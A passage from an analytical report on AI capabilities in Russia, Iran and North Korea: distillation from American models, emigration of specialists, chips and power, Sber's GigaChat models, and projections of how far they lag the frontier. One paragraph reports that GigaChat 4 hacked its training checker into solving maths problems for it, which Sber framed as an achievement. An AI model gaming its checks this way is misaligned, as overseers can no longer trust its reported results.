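DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, including one with 32 billion parameters. Ho compares their scores on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for school students; MATH, a set of easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

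| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA Diamond, where it does little better than guessing. School mathematics draws on a limited set of techniques, which examples can demonstrate. The science questions also require facts, and a small model has less room to store them. Difficulty matters too, since the model keeps only 36 percent of R1's score on AIME, a harder mathematics test.

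Narrow skills are therefore easier to transfer. A few thousand examples can cover most of one kind of task, but a broad set of abilities requires examples from every field and enough parameters to store what the model learns from them. Ho would be surprised if a model 100 times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on unfamiliar work. The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain Kimi K3's weakness in mathematics.

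Almost any state has enough compute to distil one downloadable model into another. DeepSeek distilled its models with about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion operations, about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in about three weeks.

### How much Chinese developers owe to American models

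In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

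The requests concentrated on a few valuable skills, mainly coding, reasoning and software tool use. Ho uses Nathan Lambert's figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which implies that MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, over 30 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, which could still be enough to teach a narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

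Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher's answers. Ho agrees that followers will have to build their own environments. But Anthropic's account shows that a strong model can also help with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, as a judge does in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic says distillers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of training tasks.

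Anthropic's evidence shows what these companies asked Claude but not how much their models improved, and the size of the benefit is disputed. In September, three American security agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy (CyberScoop). The agencies named six companies and put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024 (MeriTalk). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

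AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads the model-ranking company Arena, has said that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

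Some of the evidence against the Chinese companies is weak. The Jamestown Foundation describes tests in which DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it and Alibaba's Qwen-Max said it was Claude. Denain and Wu point out about a similar case that a model can learn such answers from AI-written text on the web.

The American companies' crackdown has provided a better test. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Moonshot had meanwhile started to distil models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack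 Down* describes many other Chinese developers also turning to Google.

This evidence all comes from anonymous sources. It suggests that distillation saved these companies months, but not that they can't make progress without it. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times larger.

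Losing access to platforms like OpenAI's would directly affect Russia and Iran less than China. OpenAI has linked distillation on its platform mostly to China and occasionally to Russia, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. Russia and Iran can instead distill from a downloaded model, which no company can revoke. But that model will usually be Chinese, so whatever delays Z.ai's next release also delays everyone waiting for its weights.

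### Specialists leaving Russia and Iran

About 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of Russia's tech workforce, left the country in 2022, according to Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development (cited in Dobrynin, 2025, *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*). Many left soon after the invasion of Ukraine in February, and more followed when Russia announced mobilisation in September. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, at least 100,000 have not come back, and the Labour Ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 IT workers by 2030.

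A country that loses a tenth of its programmers can still train a model, but Russia seems to have lost a much larger share of its AI specialists. Anna Fedosova, who worked in Russia's tech sector and co-founded a startup in Prague, estimated in the same article that 70 to 80 percent of the most talented AI workers had left. This is one emigrant's impression, and it may be too high because emigrants tend to know other emigrants.

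Dobrynin gives the example of the team behind Kandinsky, an image generator that the state-owned bank Sber launched in 2022. Many of its members soon left, and one joked that almost all of Russia's best specialists in the field had ended up in one rented apartment in Yerevan. If a company like MiniMax can work with fewer than 400 people, the departure of a few hundred such specialists could matter more than the departure of all the other programmers, but Russia would also not need to win back many specialists. It has raised pay and opened research centres in Kazan and Novosibirsk, but Dobrynin says this has had little effect so far.

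Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025) cites a 2021 report by the Iran Migration Observatory, in which 50 percent of people in Iranian startup communities and 44 percent of graduates intended to emigrate. They gave censorship, unpredictable internet rules and low pay as reasons. In December 2024 the government announced monthly grants for doctoral students, partly to keep them in the country. Its roadmap calls for training 600,000 AI experts by 2031, which looks unrealistic.

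Iran has AI researchers worth keeping. Papers from its top three universities for AI attract more citations than those from Russia's top three, though far fewer than those from China's. But the government also uses its academics for other work. Iranian media boasted that more than 70 professors were building AI assistants for officials, and Recorded Future thinks such projects take talent away from research.

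### Russian and Persian text

Russian is one of the most common languages on the web, and Persian is much rarer. Recorded Future found that the platform Hugging Face offers fewer models that work in Persian than in Russian, Korean or Chinese. The number of models is only an indirect sign of how much Persian text exists, because it also depends on how many people build them. Sanctions have also hindered Iranian developers. The code-sharing platform GitHub cut off Iran in 2019 and restored access in 2021 only after the US Treasury gave it a licence.

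A shortage of Persian text mainly limits how well a model handles Persian. It has little effect on the model's performance in software or biology, since most writing on those subjects is in English and anyone can download large English datasets. The shortage matters more for surveillance, which requires interpreting slang, hints and jokes in private messages.

Developers can also use existing models to generate training text in languages that lack it. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, AsiaOne reports, then scored and refined it before training smaller Qwen models. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B. An Iranian team could do the same with a downloaded model, though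 the result would repeat that model's mistakes in Persian.

Censorship further reduces the supply of training data. Chinese developers select at least part of theirs to suit the government, and Dobrynin doubts that Russia has the resources to do this as thoroughly. A state could avoid the problem by using a censored model for the public and an uncensored one for its hackers. Replacing the leading companies' private data would be harder.

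### Whether published methods and AI agents can replace experts

A newcomer in 2026 can download much of what experts had to discover. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and tools for running AI agents at scale. Lambert expects open models to be the only way most countries can gain their own foothold in AI. Magic's half-million-dollar training run shows that a small team can train a model efficiently from scratch, at least after years of work.

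The published recipes have gaps where a state would most need them. Lambert sees a general lack of high-quality recipes for the later stages of training, especially for adapting a model to a field that academic benchmarks don't cover. MiniMax and Z.ai are stronger evidence that reading published research is not enough. Both had access to all the open literature but still used most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. However, their figures end in 2025, before AI agents took over much of the programming at leading companies.

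Coding agents are the newest reason to think expertise will become less scarce. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of them, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Developers behind the frontier use them too. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, though it is hard to tell from a company's claim how much work the model did.

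*My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because experiments also take compute and engineering is only part of the work. Both figures are probably higher now, given how quickly the use of agents has grown.

A state short of engineers might gain more than that estimate implies, since engineering would be a larger part of what holds it back. An agent that can write and repair the software for a cluster would partly replace engineers who have moved to Yerevan or London. Russia and Iran can download agents that are only some months behind the best closed ones, and even these can supply far more knowledge about distributed training than most programmers have. But OpenAI and Anthropic can run better agents, and many more of them. Ho expects this to widen the gap in capability within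 a few years, even if the gap in compute stays the same.

Ordinary system administrators can run a downloaded model, and a small team can train it further using published recipes. Training a model from scratch still takes experiments, because neither engineers nor AI agents can reliably predict which methods will fail at scale unless another developer has already tested them and published the results.

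## What Russia and Iran have built

Sber, the state-controlled Russian bank behind the GigaChat models, has probably trained a model from scratch that is better than the original GPT-4, although critics dispute the model's origins. Most other large Russian companies build on the weights of Chinese models. There is no reliable evidence that Iran or North Korea has trained a model close to GPT-4's level.

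### The GigaChat models

Sber published the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview in November 2025, according to Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025). The model has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active for each token. Salute Developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* says that DeepSeek V3 inspired the design. Like V3, GigaChat 3 is a mixture of experts with DeepSeek's compact attention mechanism. It also learns to predict several tokens at once, which speeds up text generation by about 40 percent. But the paper says Sber trained the model from scratch on its own data, without using foreign weights. *GigaChat Family* (2025) makes the same claim about Sber's earlier models.

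The number of training tokens is uncertain. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a software listing, gives the commonly repeated figure of 14 trillion, while the hosting company behind immers.cloud's *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview* gives more than 20 trillion. Sber's own description mentions 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text but gives no total. With 14 trillion tokens, the compute for the final run would be:

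6 × 3.6 × 10^10 × 1.4 × 10^13 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute and close to what DeepSeek used for V3. With 20 trillion tokens the total would be 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the uncertainty doesn't change these comparisons much.

The preview model scored 56 percent on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, when Sber let it reason before answering, and 42 percent in another setup. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31 percent on the test's Diamond subset. Sber ran its own tests and doesn't specify which subset it used. Even so, the margin is large enough that GigaChat 3 probably exceeds GPT-4. Russia would then have reached GPT-4's level 32 months after OpenAI. A sevenfold saving in compute over 32 months works out to 2.1-fold a year, which is within the two- to threefold range expected of a state that trains models on its own.

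Sber has since released three more large models. In the table, SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether it can complete tasks through a command line. Sber reported all the scores itself.

| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Training FLOP | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 (36) billion | 14 trillion, unconfirmed | 3.0 × 10^24 | – | – |
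| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 (36) billion | – | – | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 (28) billion | about 11 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 42.6% | 13.5% |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 (41) billion | 20 trillion | 4.9 × 10^24 | 80.9% | 71.3% |

The token counts for the last two models come from Antipov (2026), who reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that Sber raised its target from about 11 to 20 trillion tokens. The 11 trillion figure presumably refers to GigaChat 3.5.

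GigaChat 3.1 has the same design as the preview, and its gains came largely from better data and later training. Sber added a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* reports that the model's average score rose from 43.6 to 81.6 on four tests that compare its answers with another model's.

GigaChat 3.5 departs further from DeepSeek's design. Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* describes replacing some of the attention layers with ones that use fewer resources by compressing earlier text into a fixed-size summary. The model needs about a quarter of the memory for each token in its context. Such layers can make training unstable, so Sber paired each such change with a stabilising mechanism.

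GigaChat 4 can work on a task for several hours using outside tools. In a press release reproduced in Pskov Information Agency's *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026), Sber also disclosed that during training the model had hacked the system that checked its answers, so that the system solved the mathematics problems for it instead of checking them. Sber presented this as an achievement. It at least suggests that the company now does serious reinforcement learning, since leading developers have had the same problem.

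### Whether Sber trained its own model

*A Study in Large-Scale AI Provenance Fraud and Its National Security Implications* (Duo:Uno, 2025) makes the most detailed accusation against Sber, that it took DeepSeek V3, changed it slightly and presented it as Russian. Duo:Uno, who describe themselves as television showrunners, submitted the post to LessWrong. The forum rejected it, citing its rule against text that relies on a language model and its high standard for new users.

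They say Sber has disclosed about 1,000 V100s and 700 A100s, and that training GigaChat 3 on these would take years. An A100 peaks at about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40 percent of that, 700 of them would need about 400 days to perform 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the V100s at the same utilisation would reduce this to about 250 days, but V100s are older, have less memory and would be hard to combine with the A100s.

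Sber released GigaChat 3 only about eleven months after DeepSeek published V3, and it needed some of that time for experiments and later training. It could hardly have trained a model inspired by V3 on those A100s alone. The accusers exaggerate the time needed, but they are right that the disclosed chips were too few.

But Sber may have had other chips. About 3,100 A100s or 1,000 H100s could have finished the run in three months. A100s lack native support for FP8, a compact number format that speeds up training, and Duo:Uno take its absence from GigaChat 3 as a sign that Sber had nothing better. But Sber used native FP8 for part of GigaChat 3.1's later training and for every stage of GigaChat 3.5's, so it must have owned or rented newer chips by the spring of 2026, and it may well have had them earlier.

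Duo:Uno also found that GigaChat 3's configuration file lists DeepSeek V3 as the model type. That label identifies the model's architecture, so a model that Sber trained from scratch with the same architecture could also carry it. Valentin Mamedov, who leads pretraining for GigaChat, said the team had used DeepSeek's architecture but not its weights.

GigaChat 3 also has 64 layers instead of DeepSeek's 61 and 64 attention heads per layer instead of 128, and it splits text into tokens differently. Weights for 128 heads don't fit a layer with 64, so if these changes were camouflage, as Duo:Uno see them, Sber would have had to rebuild and retrain large parts of DeepSeek's network and would have ended up with a worse model. On the general-knowledge exam MMLU, the pretrained version of GigaChat 3.1 scored 79.9 percent, while that of DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 87.5 percent.

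The remaining evidence is behavioural. Duo:Uno got GigaChat models to criticise the Russian government, and found that questions about Tiananmen Square could make them produce nonsense. The first result means little, because any model trained on large amounts of English text would absorb Western views of Russia. The second could have come from Sber training on synthetic data partly written by a Chinese model. Duo:Uno say only inherited weights could cause this, but the methods they describe cover prompts, behaviour and configuration files and don't include comparing the weights. Both companies have published their weights, so a statistical comparison could probably settle the question.

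Other outsiders have reached mixed conclusions. In January 2025 The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that Sber's earlier MAX model was based on DeepSeek's code, but that doesn't show that Sber used DeepSeek's weights. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exile newspaper with no reason to favor a Russian state bank, tested five companies' models in 2026. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that GigaChat was the only one not built on Alibaba's Qwen, though this doesn't rule out that it was built on DeepSeek.

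Sber probably trained GigaChat 3 from scratch, using a Chinese design and possibly some text written by Chinese models. The evidence for training from scratch is stronger for GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4, which have their own mix of attention layers. Sber has also published intermediate checkpoints from both training runs, so outsiders can examine how the models developed.

### Chips, money and electricity

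If Sber did train GigaChat 4 itself, training would have taken about 1,600 H100s three months at 40 percent utilisation. Sber would have needed several times as much compute in total if it devoted as large a share of its compute to experiments as MiniMax and Z.ai did. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how many modern chips it has or where they came from.

Russia now finds it much harder to get more AI chips. Its imports of graphics processors and other AI chips in 2024 were 84 percent below their pre-war level, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. That figure misses some shipments through third countries, and smuggling filled part of the gap for a while. Novaya Gazeta Europe's figures, which bne IntelliNews repeats, put grey-market imports at thousands of servers in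 2024 but only dozens in 2026. Fifty servers with eight chips each would add 400 chips, a quarter of what the GigaChat 4 run needed. Novaya Gazeta Europe also says Nvidia can now infer a chip's location from network delays and block chips in Russia.

Sber may have trained its large models in 2025 and 2026, despite the sanctions, on chips that arrived before the collapse. Those chips can keep training models for years, but Sber can't expand quickly without new ones.

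Money is a smaller obstacle, at least for a model of this size. All Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware. At $30,000 per chip, even the lower figure would buy 50,000 H100s, or 25,000 if smugglers doubled the price. But Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to invest at least $635 billion in 2026, more than 250 times the higher Russian figure. Russian companies could pay for many training runs on the scale of GPT-4 but could not keep up with the frontier.

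Domestic chips won't help Russia soon, because the Russian company Baikal expects to launch its AI accelerators around 2029 or 2030, and they already lag behind Nvidia's products. Sber has looked to China instead, but Chinese manufacturers serve their own market first, and Russian buyers may have to wait for years. Herman Gref, who runs Sber, went to China in May 2026 to negotiate for its most modern chips. A source familiar with the talks told Reuters that they had produced nothing, according to Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026).

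Electricity is also short, at least around Moscow, where most of the developers are. Utilities there are refusing to connect new data centres. Vladimir Putin acknowledged the problem at Sber's AI Journey conference in November, naming power shortages, weak grids and a lack of complex components as barriers. Russia's data centres have a total capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as one xAI site near Memphis, which already runs at 1.3 gigawatts.

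But a cluster large enough for GigaChat 4 uses little power. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1,600 of them would draw a little over 2 megawatts, less than 0.2% of Russia's data-centre capacity. The power shortage would therefore prevent Russia from building a cluster like xAI's long before it prevented Sber from training another model like GigaChat 4.

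### Kazakhstan as a possible way round the controls

Russia's neighbour Kazakhstan can still buy the chips that Russia can't. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in October 2026. The Kazakh company Freedom Holding has announced a $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub" and ordered Nvidia's B300 chips. According to Charter 97's summary of a Reuters report, Tokayev has also invited Russia's Sber and Yandex to expand their business in Kazakhstan.

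Sber could repeat its GigaChat 3 training run with a small part of such a centre. A B300 can perform roughly 2.3 × 10^15 operations a second in the number format Sber used. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 of them could finish the run in less than six weeks.

However, Tokayev offered the Russian companies a market, and the report doesn't mention anyone offering them B300s. The November 2026 US rule on remote access also applies to data centres in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan would risk its own chip supply if it broke the rule openly, though small rentals or a Kazakh front company might still escape notice.

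### The usual route in Russia

Most of Sber's competitors have taken the cheaper route of building on an existing model. Besides Sber's, Novaya Gazeta Europe tested models from four companies: Yandex, T-Bank, the phone operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries. All four had built on Qwen. T-Bank based T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen3-32B, and MTS based Cotype on Qwen2.5-32B.

Yandex once trained large models itself. In 2022 it published YaLM 100B, which took 65 days to train on 800 A100s, according to AlphaNeural's *YaLM 100B*. Yandex's documentation now says that the company started Alice AI, its main assistant, from the weights of Qwen3-235B, which took an order of magnitude less time than starting from random weights. In July 2026 Gref publicly accused Yandex of making YandexGPT 5 by fine-tuning Qwen, and Yandex denied it, according to Respublica. Yet bne IntelliNews quotes Yandex's own documentation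 as saying that the company had initialised its training with the weights of Qwen2.5-32B.

In July 2026, Putin signed a law that accommodates this practice. It creates two official categories for AI models. A Russian developer must control a "sovereign" model throughout its life and be able to reproduce it fully. A "national" model may include foreign components with open licences. The Atlantic Council notes that the stricter rules on which large models qualify take effect only in March 2027. The oil company Rosneft has said that a requirement for purely domestic models would be technically impossible to meet.

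Many Russian businesses use foreign models rather than Russian versions of them. According to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), Yandex's own models handled 54 percent of the tokens on its cloud platform in the first half of 2026, Qwen 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5 percent. If all of Yandex's own models also started from Qwen, models of Chinese origin handled close to 89 percent of the tokens.

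Russian businesses' use of Chinese models is growing quickly from a low base. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) cites MTS's cloud company as saying that its customers used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. That is about 2.2 billion tokens a day. If they all came from Qwen3-235B, four H100s could generate them at 30 percent of peak speed, or about 40 could at 3 percent. Russia's chip shortage has therefore not stopped its businesses from using Chinese models, although it would matter more for large-scale automated research.

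### Gref's estimate of the lag

At Sber's GigaConf conference in 2026, Gref said that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones "by all estimates" (Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*). He expects the lag to persist. He thinks the winners are the companies that can run many experiments in parallel, which requires a lot of compute. In September he and Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, again acknowledged that Russia was behind China and the United States (BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026)).

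Sber's published comparisons give the estimate some support, and by this measure Sber has been catching up. In March 2026 GigaChat 3.1 averaged 67.6 percent on Sber's main set of tests, slightly ahead of the 64.8 percent for a year-old version of DeepSeek V3. In July GigaChat 3.5 averaged 60.1 percent on a harder set, just below the 61.0 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, which was about seven months old. In November GigaChat 4 scored within half a point of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench, three months after GLM-5.3 was announced.

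But Sber chose the rivals and the tests. DeepSeek V3.2 was no longer the best Chinese model by July, since Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June. Faisal (2026) points out in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* that Sber left out the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, when it compared GigaChat 4 with its rivals.

The results are also very uneven. GigaChat 4 scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a public test that developers often train for. On DeepSWE, which involves longer programming projects, it scored 35.4 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, it scored 23.9 percent, compared with 43.4 percent for DeepSeek 4.1. GigaChat 4 seems to be close to the Chinese models on some kinds of work and much more than six months behind on others.

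Tests by outsiders are few, and none gives a lag in months:

- Professors at the Moscow institute Skoltech wrote 500 new multiple-choice questions on computer science, and GigaChat answered 76.9 percent correctly (Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026)). An examining commission gave it a "good", the second-best Russian grade. Skoltech compared it with a master's graduate, not with other models.
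- On MERA, a Russian-language leaderboard, the *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* entry from March 2026 shows a score of 0.712 and 22nd place. Sber had advertised the preview version as first on MERA four months earlier, with a score of 0.683.
- Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks.

No independent evaluator had tested GigaChat 4 by the end of November, and the estimate of a six-month lag behind China comes from a company with a product to sell, so it is best treated as optimistic. Even if the estimate is right, Russia's best model would be about 13 months behind the frontier, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

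### Iran

Far less is known about Iran. In March 2025 officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform. They said it used open-source software and would keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. They did not publish the kind of technical detail that Sber provides, so outsiders can't tell how good the platform is or how much of it Iranians trained themselves.

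The Persian-language models whose origins are clear were built on foreign weights. PersianMind started from Meta's Llama 2, and Dorna, from the Iranian company Part, started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Both are far weaker than GPT-4. There is no public evidence of an Iranian model at GPT-4's level trained from scratch. A secret military project is possible, but it would need a computing cluster, engineers and months of experiments.

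Iran's known hardware is tiny compared with Russia's. Its best-documented supercomputer is Simorgh, which Amirkabir University of Technology unveiled in 2021 with a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops, or 5.6 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, GigaChat 3's training run would take about 170 years. Supercomputer speeds are usually measured using more precise arithmetic than AI training needs, so this somewhat overstates the time, but correcting for that would not make the run practical.

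There is no reliable public count of the Nvidia chips that Iranian companies, universities and security services have smuggled in, and no reliable figure for what Iran has spent on AI hardware. A thousand H100s would fit into 125 servers, which a government could hide fairly easily. At $30,000 each, they would cost $30 million, or $60 million at double the price. A state that exports oil can afford that, so an Iranian government that wanted a cluster of this size would probably have more trouble finding a seller than finding the money.

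Electricity is a practical problem in Iran, which had widespread power cuts in the summers of 2024 and 2025. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs only about 1.4 megawatts, which the state could reserve for a priority project or supply from its own generators. Private companies can't count on such treatment, and they lose part of a training run each time the power fails.

During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran's government cut most of the country off from the global internet. Such shutdowns stop developers from downloading new models, data and software, but they don't affect models already running on Iranian servers. The damage that fighting has done to Iran's computing equipment is not reliably known.

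Sanctions have had mixed effects. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev writes that sanctions helped Iranian technology companies in the 2010s by keeping out foreign competitors. Iran soon had its own versions of Amazon and Uber. Members of the elite then expropriated the successful businesses, and many entrepreneurs gave up. Kiselev sees weak property rights as the main reason that Russia won't produce a company like OpenAI either. That explanation fits private companies better than state projects such as those of Sber, a state-controlled bank that has gone further in AI than any private company in Russia. In Iran, neither the state nor private investors have visibly played a similar role.

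The easiest way for Iran to get a capable model is therefore to download one. GigaChat 4 needs 16 H100s, and its smaller version, with 37 billion parameters, runs on a single H100. Any Iranian organisation with a few dozen smuggled chips could run models far better than any it could train.

### North Korea

Almost nothing reliable is known about North Korea's computing hardware, and no outsider has documented a large language model that it trained itself. Its use of other countries' models is better established. In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that North Korean hackers had used OpenAI's models to research targets and draft phishing messages, and in 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in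 February 2025, nominally enough to buy 50,000 H100s at $30,000 each. But sellers, electricity and experienced engineers would be hard to find, so downloaded models and stolen access are a much more plausible route.

### Reaching a level late without closing the gap

Sber's record is the best available evidence of what a sanctioned mid-tier state can build from scratch. The bank took almost three years to pass GPT-4, and did so after DeepSeek had published an efficient design. Yandex had years of experience and its own cluster, so it could have tried the same thing, but it chose to start from Qwen. A company that mainly wants a good product has little reason to train ten times as long for a model that may turn out worse.

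Russia has passed GPT-4 but is still not close to the frontier. GigaChat 4 took about 1.6 times as much training compute as GigaChat 3 had a year earlier, while the compute used for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year. Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute as GigaChat 4 and was released 16 months earlier. Sber's later models have still improved much faster than its compute has grown. Their score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 8.6 to 80.9 percent in eight months. Most of that gain must have come from better data, design and later training, all of which the leading companies are improving too.

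## Projected dates for Russia and Iran to match earlier frontier models

Thirty-two months after GPT-4's release, Sber published a better model. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS had projected a delay of about that length for any country cut off from new AI chips. He extended the trends of the time in algorithms, chips and spending to estimate when different groups could afford to train a model of a given ability.

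### A projection from March 2024

The calculation starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. The final training run cost an estimated $50 million. Scharre assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months (a 2.7-fold increase per year) and that the number of operations per dollar doubles every 2.1 years (a 1.4-fold increase per year). The cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 therefore falls 3.7-fold a year, to $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

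The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The 95 percent interval for that rate runs from a doubling every 5.3 months to one every 13 months. The 2026 price would be about $25,000 at the fast end and $1 million at the slow end. Scharre presents all the figures as what would happen if trends continued, not as predictions.

Scharre assumes that export controls work perfectly, so a country under them never gets a better chip than Nvidia's A100 from 2020, but that it still learns every new algorithm. Compared with a developer that has the newest chips, the country pays twice as much for the same training run in 2022, almost four times as much in 2024 and about ten times as much in 2027. Scharre concludes that such a country can match former frontier models two to three years late.

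That lag is about how long better algorithms take to offset the extra cost of old chips. If algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, they offset the sevenfold penalty of 2026 in 2.0 years and the 14-fold penalty of 2028 in 2.7 years. These times assume that a country spends as much on the training run as the leader did. A country that spends a tenth as much waits another 2.3 years. China might match the leader's spending, but Russia and Iran probably would not.

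Some of Scharre's dollar figures also fall faster than the report's assumptions allow. A 2026 frontier model would at first cost the restricted country over $10 billion, and the report projects that this will fall to around $50 million by 2030 through better algorithms alone. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, the cost falls 52-fold in four years, to about $200 million. The lower figure seems to include gains from better chips, which the report assumes the country cannot get.

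### How the projection has held up

The price forecast for 2024 was accurate. DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost $5.6 million at rental prices, and the model scored well above GPT-4. At the same price per operation, Phi-4 would have cost about $1.6 million, although Microsoft trained it partly on text generated by OpenAI's models.

The $250,000 figure may even be too high for 2026. Magic spent about $0.5 million to match the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much stronger model than GPT-4. But these are the best results among many developers. Mistral matched GPT-4 in July 2024 with about as much compute as OpenAI had used.

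Frontier training runs have grown more slowly than in Scharre's simplest projection, in which compute doubles every seven months and reaches 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. The reported training compute for GPT-6 Astra is less than half of that. Slower growth leaves followers with less compute to match.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, much less than two to three years, but China never faced the perfect export controls that Scharre assumed. Nvidia sold Chinese companies about 100,000 A800 and H800 chips before Washington banned those too, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

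Russia is a better test, since its chip imports collapsed. In January 2025 The Moscow Times put Sber's GigaChat MAX roughly level with ChatGPT-3.5, which was then about two years old, but it based this on parameter counts, which are a poor measure of ability. GigaChat 3 is stronger evidence. It came out 32 months after GPT-4's release and 39 months after OpenAI finished training it, so Russia's lag was at the upper end of Scharre's range or slightly beyond it, with far less money than the leaders.

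### What Russians say about the gap

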